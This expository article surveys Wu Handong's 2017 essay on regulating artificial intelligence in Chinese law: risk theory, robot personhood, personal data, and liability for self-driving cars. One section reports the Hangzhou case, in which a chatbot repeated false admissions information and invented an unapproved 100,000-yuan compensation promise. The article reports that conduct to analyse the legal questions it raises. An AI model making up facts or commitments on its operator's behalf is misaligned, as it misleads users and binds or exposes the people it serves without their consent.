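# Wu Handong on the legal regulation of artificial intelligence in China

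## Wu Handong and his 2017 essay on AI and law

Wu Handong (吴汉东, born 1951) is a Chinese scholar of intellectual property law and of civil law, which covers property, contracts, injuries and personal status. In 2017 he published an early Chinese survey of the legal questions that artificial intelligence raises, and he has written on several of them since.

Wu trained in law at the Zhongnan Institute of Finance and Economics and took his doctorate at Renmin University, according to China Vitae, an online directory of prominent people in China. He became president of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in 2000 and has advised the Supreme People's Court. According to the directory, he did pioneering research on the use of copyrighted works without permission and proposed a system of "incorporeal property rights", which are rights over valuable things with no physical form, such as an invention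 or a firm's business information. Work on such rights often raises the question of whether something new fits an existing legal category or needs its own, and Wu later asked this about robots.

### The setting in 2017

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in three straight games. China's cabinet, the State Council, then made AI a national priority in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), dated July 8. It instructed every provincial government and ministry to carry out the plan, whose stated purpose was to seize a strategic opportunity and give China a first-mover advantage.

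The plan also contained a warning, which legal scholars soon took up. Wang Liming (2018) quotes it in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, an article on AI's challenges to civil law. The State Council calls AI a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, strike at law and social ethics, invade privacy and test the norms of international relations. The two aims conflict most plainly over data, since the plan calls for both huge data resources to feed AI and stronger privacy protection.

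It is unclear how much the plan settled. China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in both building AI and governing it with suitable laws, but Lucero (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, cautioned that plans do not always reflect reality. Lucero judged that the country's AI ambitions had until then served rhetorical and political ends more than substantive ones. The plan left nearly all the legal content to be worked out, which gave a law professor in 2017 good reason to write about the subject.

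Wu's nine-page essay appeared that autumn in the journal 法律科学 (Science of Law). Its title, 人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制, means roughly "Institutional Arrangements and Legal Regulation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". This account relies on two 2018 articles that cite the essay, so the wording is theirs rather than Wu's. The articles cover his views on how early the law should act against a risk, the legal status of robots, and the rules needed for personal data. The essay also deals with machine-made works and with harm caused by automated systems, including self-driving cars.

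### AI as a risk that society makes

Before he wrote about AI, Wu set out a theory of technological risk in *知识产权的制度风险与法律控制* (Wu 2012), an article on the risks built into intellectual property law. The theory comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in his 1986 book *Risk Society* that society itself produces the gravest dangers people now face. Beck argued that the leading economic, legal and political institutions help to create these dangers and to hide them.

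In 2012 Wu applied this to his own field, intellectual property law, which he described as an achievement that may also be a source of danger. He named cultural, ecological, genetic and online risks, and treated them mainly as "endogenous", meaning that they arise from within the system of rights. For example, a patent system that rewards genetic engineering is partly responsible for its effects.

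His remedy was to integrate legal control with technical regulation, and he wanted lawyers to think about responsibilities as well as rights. He also proposed supplementing ordinary intellectual property with protection for traditional knowledge, a reserved public domain, open-access and sharing agreements, and prizes for innovation. These supplements are concrete enough to show what a legislature would have to do to adopt them.

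The 2017 essay carries the risk-society idea over to AI. Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控*, a study of the safety risks of AI applications, cite it for two connected claims. One is that legal scholars who study the risk society should concentrate on legal institutions and legal order. The other is a standard for action: legal rules should regulate and prevent even a minor source of danger, or a disaster that is not very likely. (The page numbers Zhang and Li give fall outside the essay's actual range, so their paraphrase is hard to match to a passage.)

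This standard is very demanding, and a lawmaker could not apply it as it stands. It would subject both a toy that talks to children and a weapon that picks its own targets to the law, because both carry some danger, but it does not show how strictly to regulate each. It also does not weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm avoided, which is a problem when the government has just ordered the whole country to develop the technology quickly.

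Zhang and Li propose a scheme to fill the gap. They make safety the law's central value and sort AI uses by how far they threaten it. Firms could build and sell AI for most uses without permission. Machines with emotions or self-awareness would need a permit, as would systems autonomous enough to raise doubts about human control. For these autonomous systems, regulators would have to determine which decisions the system may make alone and which a person must make. Autonomous weapons would be banned, as would brain-like technology that might overturn human society, though researchers could still study the latter.

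The scheme is usable, but it fits poorly with the standard Zhang and Li took from Wu, that the law must head off even unlikely disasters. They believe that a machine with a sense of "I" would come to see humans as alien and would threaten their survival. They would still license such machines, because they could keep lonely people company and help treat autistic children. It is hard to see how a permit could be enough to prevent the disaster they predict. They are in effect weighing a benefit against a risk, which Wu's standard does not allow.

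Chinese scholars still disagree about this. The article *中國人工智能立法* (2026), on the country's coming AI legislation, objects to laws organised around lists of risks because they treat dangers from different stages of the technology as simultaneous and AI as uniform. Wu's standard is open to that objection, since it depends on whether a danger exists and not on what a given system can do or where someone is using it. Wang Yi (2026) argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that AI legislation has stalled because lawmakers keep trading efficiency, safety and innovation against one another. She would make trust the purpose of a single AI statute that coordinates all three. That may not resolve the difficulty, as someone would still have to decide how much safety trust requires.

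Law is one of several instruments for regulating AI. China began with soft law, meaning principles and guidelines that carry no legal penalty, and later moved to binding rules. The chapter *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* traces this shift and groups the resulting legal requirements under data, algorithms, platforms and application scenarios. The binding rules did not come as one AI code, and in 2026 Wang Yi still described them as scattered across the branches of law, with gaps in some places and double regulation in others.

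### Subjects and objects

A second part of the essay concerns the division between subjects and objects, the most basic in civil law. A civil subject (民事主体) is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Chinese law recognises three kinds: natural persons (human beings); legal persons (法人), such as companies; and unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships. Nearly everything else the law deals with is an object. People can own, sell, damage or be hurt by an object, but it cannot own property or be sued.

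It is reasonable to ask whether a robot could be a civil subject because the law already recognises legal persons that are not human. A company has no body or feelings, yet it can sign a lease and sue its landlord. Being a machine therefore does not by itself rule a robot out. Wang Liming asks whether the law should treat a robot like an ordinary machine or an animal, or like a person.

Wu answers that a robot is an object, since it remains under the control of people or organisations that are already civil subjects. This matters for the whole essay, because if a robot is never a subject, every rule about AI is a rule for the people and companies that design, sell or use it. The demand to prevent small risks therefore falls on them, which makes it much more ordinary than it sounds.

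### Personal data, from diagnosis to rule

Wang Liming sets out the steps from a worry about AI and privacy to a proposed law, citing Wu's essay for the last step.

AI systems learn from data, so their builders have a reason to collect as much as possible. Collection keeps getting cheaper, which makes large-scale gathering routine. AI can also defeat the barriers meant to prevent collection. Wang describes what he calls China's first case of offenders using AI to steal personal information, in which their software took milliseconds to read the verification codes that guarded the data. Victims struggle to prove what happened. For example, someone filmed through a window by a drone often cannot even find out who was flying it.

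Wang then notes that the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which the legislature passed in March 2017, protected personal information but had no rule specifically about collecting or using it with AI. Citing Wu, he concludes that future legislation should contain special rules to stop the unlawful collection, leaking and sale of data in AI applications.

This is more specific than most of what Chinese scholars were writing about AI at the time, since it calls for a statute to deal with three named kinds of conduct. But it is not yet a workable rule, because it doesn't specify what would make a collection unlawful, who would enforce the ban or what a victim could claim. Part of it was also already law. Article 111 of the same General Provisions prohibited unlawfully collecting or trading in personal information, with or without AI.

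The proposal also misses inference, which may be the more distinctive danger. Zhang and Li point out that Chinese privacy protection rested on consent to collection, and that AI can work out facts a person never agreed to disclose. It can derive private information from public records, and it can learn about someone's friends and relatives from that person's own data. Because no one in such a case has unlawfully collected, leaked or sold anything, a law against those three acts would not cover the inference.

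Chinese legislators later partly closed that gap. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company that makes automated decisions about people must keep the results fair. If a decision significantly affects someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The duty applies to how a company uses its inferences, a later stage than the one the 2018 proposal addressed.

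### Reception and the charge of false problems

Established civil lawyers took up the essay quickly. Wang Liming, a professor at Renmin University, used it in an article that urged the drafters of China's Civil Code to leave room for AI. Zhang and Li based their argument for regulation partly on the essay's view of risk, and they grouped Wu with Wang and the legal scholar Zheng Ge as opponents of legal personhood for machines. Wang, Zhang and Li agreed with Wu and wanted support for particular steps, and they do not test his reasoning much.

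The larger disagreement was over whether AI called for new legal thinking at all. Ma Changshan (2018) thought that it did. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革*, an article on legal change in the age of the smart internet, he wrote of a "legal revolution" that would reach legal theory, legislation and the work of the courts, with new ideas of justice for data, code and algorithms. He believed existing rules no longer cover a world in which people and machines act together and physical and virtual space overlap.

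Liu Yanhong (2019) took the opposite side in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*. Liu, a professor at Southeast University in Nanjing whose examples come largely from criminal law, accused Chinese research on AI and law of an "anti-intellectual" turn. She noted that publications on AI in her field had increased sharply from 2017, perhaps because of the State Council's plan, and suspected that many authors were following a fashion. She doesn't mention Wu in her text or notes, but it is fair to test his essay against her criticism because it belongs to the literature she describes.

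Part of Liu's complaint is about loose use of the word "AI". She separates automation, in which a machine repeats a set process, from autonomy, in which it makes its own choices. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany killed a worker, and legal scholars later cited the death as a case of AI doing harm. Liu considers it an industrial accident with ordinary machinery. She is equally scornful of articles that treat cash-machine fraud as an AI issue, since China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Her criticism applies to some of the work that builds on Wu, since Wang Liming uses the Volkswagen death as an example, as do Zhang and Li.

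Her more serious charge is that scholars invent problems. Her main example is Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017. Liu calls the grant a publicity stunt and the debate about legal personhood that followed a completely false problem. Wu's essay appeared in the fifth of its journal's six issues for 2017, so he had almost certainly written it before the announcement. He also reached the conclusion Liu favours, that a robot is not a legal subject. She could reply that even raising the question was pointless, but that seems too strict, because other Chinese scholars were arguing in print that machines should have legal personhood and somebody had to explain why they should not.

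Liu's real disagreement with Wu is over copyright. Wu treats AI-generated content as an open legal question, while Liu considers it a false one. She argues that a program that writes poems combines words by template without understanding love or loneliness, so its output lacks originality and is not a work. Whether or not this is correct under copyright law, it answers the question, which contradicts her claim that the question does not exist. Chinese courts have since had to rule on the same question.

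If scholars are discussing weak AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, Liu thinks its effect on the law is slight and existing rules can cope. If they mean strong AI, with a mind and will of its own, she argues that they are writing laws for something whose arrival no scientist can predict, and which would hardly feel bound by today's jurists' rules. In her view, AI challenges only how old doctrine applies to new situations, such as how much care a human operator now has to take.

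The first half of the dilemma is dated. Liu was thinking of speech-to-text for court clerks and software that searches past judgments. The systems in everyday use now do far more, yet no one supposes they have a will. Personal data was a counterexample even in 2019. Harms involving personal data can occur without strong AI, and they were already reaching the courts. Existing law addressed them only in part, since Article 111 covered theft and sale but automated judgments about people needed new legislation.

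The second half bears on Wu's standard of prevention. A duty to guard against unlikely disasters could easily be used to justify statutes for imaginary robots, and Zhang and Li's rules for self-aware machines go some way in that direction. But Liu accepts that preventive laws can make sense when they are aimed at human conduct, because people and companies can be deterred. Wu's robots are always under somebody's control, so his preventive rules would govern those people and companies. Her criticism still applies to him on the question of degree, because he gives no way to tell a risk that justifies a statute from one that ordinary doctrine can handle.

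## Why Wu denies legal personhood to AI

Wu compares the robot with the two main kinds of civil subject that Chinese law already had, the human being and the organisation, and finds that it matches neither. Feng Jie (2019) reports this part of the essay in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, a study of whether AI can be a legal subject. Together with Wu's point about control, it gives an argument in four steps:

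1. A natural person is a civil subject as a living human being, and a robot is not one.
2. A company is a civil subject because it has an independent will and consists of human beings. A robot does not consist of human beings.
3. People and companies, which are already civil subjects, control the robot.
4. The robot therefore does not yet qualify as a separate subject, so it is an object.

Human control alone does not rule out legal personhood. Parents control a young child and directors control a company, yet the child and the company are both civil subjects. Control matters here only because the robot has already failed the other two tests. When something goes wrong, a court can then look for the person who controls the robot.

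The premise about companies also does not clearly fit every legal person. Chinese law counts a charitable foundation as a legal person, although it has donated money and no members. A foundation does have a council of people who make its decisions, so a defender of Wu could say that every legal person acts through human beings whose decisions count as its own.

Feng explains how a company acts through people. A company's articles name the people who may act for it. When one of them signs a lease, the law attributes the signature to the company, and the company owes the rent. A robot has no people acting for it in this way. The law would instead have to attribute the robot's act to some person who is responsible for it.

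### "Not yet"

Feng summarizes Wu as saying that robots are "not yet" (尚不足以) fit for independent status. Wu therefore seems to limit his conclusion to present technology, although the wording is Feng's.

The same phrase appears in comments that the electronics company Xiaomi prepared for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. According to *WIPO 意见反馈问题整理*, robots under the control of natural and legal persons are not yet fit for independent subject status. The Chinese wording (尚不足以取得独立的主体地位) is identical to Feng's summary of Wu, and Xiaomi gives the same reason as Wu. It is plausible that Xiaomi borrowed from Wu, but the match with Feng's summary doesn't prove it, and Xiaomi does not name Wu. The idea was also common in the industry. iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company, told the same agency in quite different words that there is always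 a human operator behind the AI.

Xiaomi explicitly limits its denial of personhood to the present "weak AI era". It would not disturb the foundations of the system now, but leaves open whether much stronger AI would change who counts as a civil subject. It also gives a reason that Feng's summary of Wu omits. People decide how to train a program, and if they label photographs of dogs as cats, the program will call a dog a cat. If the program were a legal person, its trainers could train it however they liked and leave it to bear the liability alone.

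The time limit is hard to apply because these authors mean different things by "weak" and "strong". iFLYTEK calls a system weak if it learns from existing data and produces results under its operator's rules. Feng calls a system strong if it can draw general patterns from samples by itself, which covers nearly every chatbot now in use. Sun Zhanli (2018) gives lawmakers more definite criteria in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, an article on the legal personality of intelligent robots. Under Sun's criteria, a robot would need autonomous awareness and an ability to express intentions to have legal personality. The second is easier to check, since there is no agreed test for awareness.

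### Limited persons and electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a status of "electronic person" under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would have to make good any damage they cause. In April 2018 a group of AI and robotics experts published an open letter urging the EU to drop the idea on technical, legal and ethical grounds.

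Guo Shaofei (2018) argues in *“电子人”法律主体论* that the "electronic person" should be a legal subject in China. Guo points out that the State Council's 2017 plan called for clarity about the "legal subject" of AI and the rights and duties involved. The phrase "legal subject" could equally mean the machine or the people behind it.

Guo mainly disputes the premise that AI is simply an object under people's control. Guo argues that even weak AI judges and acts for itself within the programs people give it. A cash machine does not count because it only follows fixed steps. An electronic person would be an electronic machine or system that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously.

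The precedents Guo cites are weak. In 2010 Paro, a robot seal that keeps elderly people company, received a Japanese household register that named its inventor as its father. In February 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that the software of a self-driving car could count as its "driver" under federal law. But Google had asked how vehicle safety standards applied to such cars, not whether software can own a car or be sued over a crash. Guo admits that such cases are few and that some are only suggestions.

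Guo's argument from autonomy is better, but it does not refute Wu. A horse also chooses its path within limits its rider sets, and it is still property. Guo has to show that autonomy makes something a legal subject, not merely that it reduces human control.

Yuan Zeng, who like Wu published in the autumn of 2017, proposed limited personhood instead. According to *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law* (Yang and Fanaei, 2023), Yuan accepts that AI remains a tool, and that it would differ fundamentally from a human being even if it developed a will. But Yuan would give AI limited rights and duties under special rules, because it acts independently and has only a limited ability to bear the consequences.

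This challenges the last step of Wu's argument, that whatever is not a legal subject must be an object. Feng replies that there is no halfway status. A company has fewer rights and duties than a human being and cannot go to prison, yet it is a legal subject. The law first decides whether something can hold rights, and only then how many. That seems right, but it mostly changes how we describe Yuan's proposal, since a robot could be a legal subject and still have only the three rights Yuan would give it.

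In *人工智能民事主体资格论*, on whether AI can be a civil subject, Shi Guanbin (2019) argues that compulsory insurance could give such a robot money to pay with, as registered capital does for a company. Shi sees no objection in principle to robot personhood, arguing that it would not contradict the nature of a legal subject, lower the standing of human beings or violate ethics. For Shi, the choice depends on whether personhood would serve human interests, and there is no pressing need for it while existing law can still solve the problems. Wu agrees that the law should not grant robots personhood now, but his reason is that they lack something a legal person needs.

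Shi's robot would own very little. In an earlier article on copyright in robot-made works, Shi proposes that the owner hold whatever the robot earns. Victims could claim those earnings only after the insurance money. Feng also objects that insurance does not require personhood, since people already insure cars and pets, which are not legal subjects.

Separate personhood could even hurt victims. Feng imagines a pet owner who sets aside a sum as the pet's own property, then tells someone the pet has bitten to claim only from that sum. Companies protect their shareholders in much the same way, but the law accepts this because it helps people to invest and trade. Supporters of robot personhood need to show a comparable benefit, and Guo argues that limiting the liability of the people behind the robot would encourage them to develop AI. Whether that benefit justifies leaving some victims without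 full compensation is a policy question that the nature of robots does not settle.

Scholars continue to make such proposals. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022), the latter a doctoral candidate at Wu's university, set out a system of private-law personality for AI in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*. A more recent article, *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, defends AI personhood as a legal fiction that serves human interests, with a human supervisor and rules for ending the AI's status. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) would treat generative AI as a person of limited capacity, like an older child, and give it a guardian. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that control alone rules out personhood. But a child is a civil subject because it is human, not because it has a guardian, so AI would need some other ground for being a subject.

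### Companies, chimpanzees and robots

Feng defends Wu's conclusion with a stricter theory, which sets two conditions for being a legal subject. The entity must have a will that can understand rights and duties and respond to them, and lawmakers must have good reason to grant it those rights and duties. Slaves had such a will, but lawmakers refused to make them legal subjects. A company meets the first condition through the people who act for it, and lawmakers make it a legal subject because doing so serves human needs.

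Animals are the harder comparison. Chimpanzees share almost 99 per cent of human DNA, recognise themselves in mirrors and mourn their dead. Feng argues that they still fall short, because they learn only which acts have which results. If a keeper hits a chimpanzee for snatching another's banana, it stops snatching bananas, but it has not learned that snatching is wrong. Similarly, a robot learns that one action is permitted and another is penalised. Feng concludes that the robot is closer to an animal than to a company. This conclusion also covers strong AI, so it goes further than Wu's position that AI should not yet have legal personhood.

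The theory is flawed because its condition about will would exclude newborn babies, who cannot grasp a duty either, even though Chinese law gives every human being the capacity to hold rights from birth. Wu's simpler test, being a living human, includes them. The claim about robots also needs more support than it did in 2019, because a chatbot can now state a rule, apply it to new facts and explain why breaking it would be wrong. Feng could answer, perhaps rightly, that the chatbot does this without understanding, but the argument would then depend on a theory of understanding that Feng does not supply.

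Yang Lixin, a law professor at Renmin University, starts from the human body. He and the doctoral student Mehrnoush Fanaei list three elements of a natural person: a human body and brain, an independent will, and the ability to play a social role. They point out that a robot has no human cells, class it as an object, and would leave the harm it causes to product liability law. The three elements explain well enough why a robot is not a natural person, which few people dispute, but they do not rule out giving it a status like a company's. Ruling that out still requires Wu's premise about organisations.

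### A promise nobody approved

Suppose a company's AI agent promises a customer something that nobody at the company approved. By Wu's argument, the agent is an object under somebody's control. But no human chose this promise, so it is unclear in what sense anybody controlled the agent.

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided a similar case in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), from the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the facts. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the error and generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. After the user gave it the university's own admissions information,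 the chatbot acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that AI is not a civil subject, so it cannot make a declaration of intent, the act by which a person takes on a contractual obligation, or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The promise was not the company's own declaration either, because the company had not used the chatbot to set out or convey its intentions, and there was no evidence that it had ever shown a willingness to be bound by the chatbot's output. The court also thought that social convention and trading habits gave the user no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. It applied an ordinary fault standard to the false information and dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed.

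The court reached the same result as Wu, but it relied on existing statutes. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in 浙江法治报 that AI is not biologically human and that current law has not made it a civil subject. The court was closer to Guo on control, since it found that providers of generative AI cannot adequately foresee or control what their systems generate. If that is right, Wu's premise about control is false for individual outputs, though it remains true in the looser sense that the company runs the system and can switch it off. This looser control explains why the company is responsible for the system in general, but it does not determine whether a particular promise the system generates binds the company.

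Courts elsewhere have held businesses responsible for their chatbots. Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* (2024) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for what its website chatbot told consumers, rejecting the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

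In both cases the chatbot was answering on behalf of a business about its own services, while the Hangzhou chatbot was describing a university its operator didn't run. This difference probably matters more than the nature of AI. A business can be held responsible for a chatbot's statements without anyone treating the chatbot as a person.

An AI agent that a company uses to sell or negotiate would be closer to the Canadian and German cases. The company does use such a system to convey its intentions, and the customer has better grounds for relying on it. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system already binds the party that uses the system. A court could apply that rule without treating the AI as anyone's legal agent, but it would still have to decide whether the rule covers a promise far outside what the company intended.

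Guo thinks personhood would work better in such cases. In Guo's example, a care robot notices that supplies are short and orders good but expensive replacements. If the robot is an object, the person in its care bears the whole cost, but if it is an electronic person, it can be their agent and agency law applies. This is an advantage because agency law has long dealt with people who exceed their authority. But a legislature could write a similar rule for AI systems without also letting them own property or be sued.

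## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

If a robot is an object, as Wu holds, it cannot owe anyone compensation, so a person or company has to pay. Wang Liming says this would be the robot's creator or whoever manages it, under existing law on product quality and torts (wrongs for which the victim can claim compensation).

Wang cites Wu's essay when discussing personal data, not liability, so this list doesn't show which rule Wu would choose. Wu's premise that people or companies control every robot does not settle whether the user, the owner or the manufacturer should pay, or whether traffic law should still depend on identifying a driver. One can infer how well each rule fits the premise, but Wu may allocate liability differently.

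Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks her leg. In one version, the owner had switched on the self-driving function on a road where the manual forbids it. In another, the software failed to recognise her as a person. In a third, investigators find no defect, or find one that nobody could have known about when the manufacturer sold the car.

### What the pedestrian has to prove

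Chinese law has four rules that might help her, and they differ mainly in what she must prove. Three are in the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, and the fourth is Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | How the defendant can escape or pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Fault (Civil Code, Article 1165) | The defendant acted carelessly or deliberately, and this injured her | The claim fails if she cannot prove fault |
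| Product liability (Article 1202) | The product had a defect, and the defect injured her | By proving, for example, that the defect arose after the product went on the market, or that the science of the time could not have revealed it |
| Vicarious liability (Article 1191) | An employee wrongfully injured her while doing the job | By showing that the employee did nothing wrong or was not doing the job; careful hiring is no defence |
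| Traffic liability (Article 76) | The car hit and injured her | By proving that she was partly at fault, or that she caused the crash on purpose |

### The owner misused the car

The pedestrian's claim is easiest here, because the owner was at fault and traffic law already covers the case. China's compulsory traffic insurance pays first. Under limits that regulators set in 2020, it pays up to 200,000 yuan when the insured side is responsible for the crash, including up to 18,000 for medical treatment. Any voluntary insurance pays next, and the owner pays the rest. This fits Wu's premise well, since the person who controlled the car also did wrong. The pedestrian could still lose out if the owner has no money, or if the culprit was an untraceable hacker.

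It is less obvious who counts as the driver. Shen Jianbo's study of Chinese liability for self-driving accidents, *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* (2024), treats the driver's liability separately from that of the owner or keeper. They are often the same person in an ordinary car, but a fully automated car may have an owner and no driver. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on self-driving cars, the driver is liable if there is one, and the owner or manager is generally liable if a fully automated car was running without a driver.

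### The software had a defect

The pedestrian can now bring a product liability claim against either the manufacturer or the seller, without having to show that anyone wrote the code carelessly.

Wang Liming thinks robots make it harder to decide who is liable. He describes a trade fair in Shenzhen in November 2016 where a robot called Xiaopang ("Little Fatty") malfunctioned, smashed the glass of a display stand without any command and left one person injured. He argues that the inventor of the program should be liable for such harm, not simply the robot's producer, and that the inventor may be hard to identify because several parties often develop a program together. But someone injured because of a car's software need not identify who developed it. The manufacturer sold the software as part of the car, so she can claim from the manufacturer, which then has to work out which supplier to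 pursue.

Wang distinguishes a technical fault in a car from a failure of the program that drives it. He would let the victim of a technical fault claim from the driver under traffic and tort law. If the program failed, he thinks it would be unfair for the driver to bear the whole loss, but he does not say how to divide it. The distinction is hard to maintain for a self-driving car, because the program does the driving. It seems better to separate the question of who compensates the victim first from the question of who bears the cost in the end. The Shenzhen regulations do this by having the driver, owner or manager compensate the victim, then letting them recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

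Her main difficulty with product liability is proof, because she lacks the manufacturer's driving logs and its understanding of the software. Ning and Li (2020), in *The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response*, would reverse the burden of proof for design defects, so she would win unless the other side showed the design was sound. They would also make the designers of AI liable without fault, alongside the existing defendants, and would count a breach of ethical norms as a defect. The reversed burden would probably help her most, because it would spare her a technical dispute she is badly placed to win.

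### Nobody can show a defect, or nobody could have known of it

Product liability may give the pedestrian nothing in this version. If she cannot show a defect, her claim fails. If the defect was one that science could not have revealed when the car went on the market, the manufacturer has a complete defence. Once a defect comes to light, the manufacturer must warn owners or recall the cars, and it is liable for further harm if it acts too slowly, but this duty protects only later victims.

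Traffic law helps her more. One clause of Article 76 makes the vehicle's side liable to a pedestrian who was not at fault. Another caps the liability of the vehicle's side at 10 per cent of the loss if that side was not at fault. It is unclear which clause applies when neither side was at fault. Compulsory insurance pays much less if the insured side bears no responsibility for the crash, at most 19,900 yuan. Only 1,800 yuan of that is for medical treatment, which is unlikely to cover a broken leg.

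Vicarious liability suits Wu's emphasis on control, because it makes whoever directs the work responsible for it, but a court or legislature would have to extend the rule by analogy to fill the gap. The rule covers harm done by another person, and for Wu the car is not a person. It also requires a wrongful act, and it is hard to say what that act would be when the car has no defect.

One such extension is Shi's idea of a "controlled act" (支配性行为), which treats whatever a robot does as its owner's indirect act. If the robot breaks a contract, for example, the owner has broken it. Shi is more cautious about car crashes, and would combine product liability with the rules on harm caused by objects. Shi would also add insurance, because causation works unusually in such cases.

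The caution seems right for private owners. Someone asleep in the back of their own car directs it much less than an employer directs an employee. A company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis is closer to an employer, because it decides where the cars work, takes the fares and can spread the cost of accidents over many rides. Under Wu's premise both the owner and the company are controllers, so a court would need a further distinction to decide when to apply vicarious liability.

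The American lawyer John Frank Weaver would have the machine pay in this situation. In *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019), a translated extract from his book on robots and the law, he first asks whether a human supervisor was at fault. People would have to supervise AI that mainly improves their own performance, but not AI that mainly makes life more convenient. If no supervisor was at fault, nobody else caused the accident, and the product had no defect, Weaver would give the AI legal personhood and pay the victim from insurance or a reserve fund. He argues that this reflects the true cause of the accident and compensates victims promptly.

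Under a similar proposal, manufacturers, developers and drivers would set up a fund for smart cars, and the law would treat the car as a limited kind of person with the fund as its assets. Feng Jue describes this idea in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, an article on the assets available to pay for self-driving accidents. Feng opposes giving the car personhood, arguing that those who want to make a robot a legal person have to justify it. Personhood would add nothing for an injured pedestrian, since a fund or an insurer could pay her without it.

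Insurance is therefore the alternative that best fits Wu's view of robots. Wang Liming proposes a new compulsory liability insurance for driverless cars, but he does not specify who would buy it or how much it would cover. Liability insurance also ordinarily pays only what the insured person owes, so if nobody owes the pedestrian anything, it pays nothing. To close this gap, the policy would have to cover crashes in which nobody was at fault and no defect was found.

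Shi proposes a more detailed scheme, meant for robots with legal personhood. Each robot would leave the factory with a fixed amount of insurance cover, and after a payout the owner could insure it again. If insurers refused, the robot could no longer take part in transactions or other civil activities, and an owner who let it continue would be liable for the consequences. This would give insurers a way to take dangerous robots out of use, and it would work equally well for robots that the law treats as objects.

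### The law now and the scholars' draft

The Civil Code that the legislature passed in 2020 has no special rule on harm caused by AI systems, despite Wang Liming's appeal to its drafters. The pedestrian therefore still depends on the general rules above. In *New Challenges Posed by Robots to China's Civil Code* (2022), Wang still argued that China needs an updated code.

The most detailed proposal since then is a draft AI statute by seven experts, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. One of the seven, Xu Xiaoben, teaches at Wu's university, but this does not show that Wu influenced the text. Another, Zheng Zhifeng, had translated Weaver into Chinese, but the draft does not adopt Weaver's solution. Under the draft's liability chapter, all claims are made against people, companies or their insurers, as Wu's premise requires.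 Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says the draft has no legal effect but indicates current academic thinking.

If the owner misused the car, Article 86 of the draft would make the owner liable for fault, and the company that provided the AI would also be liable if it had failed in its own duties. The draft encourages developers to build limits on use into their products, though only to prevent illegal activities. This could matter to the pedestrian, because if the manufacturer could easily have blocked self-driving on forbidden roads, the owner's misuse may not be the only cause of the accident. However, the draft excludes the use of AI for "personal or family affairs". Read literally, this could exempt an owner driving home from work, and the pedestrian would have to rely on traffic law instead.

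The draft keeps product liability for defective software. It would also let a provider or user who has compensated the injured person recover the money from the producer and seller. That answers Wang's worry about fairness to drivers without making the injured person wait while the companies argue.

When nobody can show a defect, the draft would help her only in part. An ordinary provider pays if it has breached its duties under the statute, while a provider of "critical" AI pays unless it can prove that it was not at fault. If the car counted as critical, she would be much better off, because she would not have to prove a defect or explain the software. But a manufacturer that could show it had taken proper care would owe her nothing under this article. She could not rely on insurance either. Article 91 would let her claim directly from an insurer if the provider or user had a policy, but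 Article 26 only encourages companies to buy one.

Fault is also the standard in the Hangzhou chatbot case, in which a user sued over false information about a university. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court held that generative AI is not a "product", so strict product liability does not apply. Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer therefore has to prove that the provider was careless. The court published the ruling as a "typical case", which other courts can choose to follow.

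Commentators disagree about whether this is right. Law.asia's *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit* argues that the Product Quality Law is not restricted to physical objects, and that a companion chatbot can reasonably count as a digital product. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu (not Wu Handong) prefers fault-based liability and argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability.

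Fault seems a reasonable standard when an AI system gives wrong information, because the user can often check it. The standard is harder to defend when a system physically injures a pedestrian who never chose to use it. She could still bring a product liability claim despite the Hangzhou ruling, since a car is plainly a product and its software is part of it. Her claim would be more difficult if manufacturers sold self-driving as a separate online service, because they could then argue that the service is not a product.

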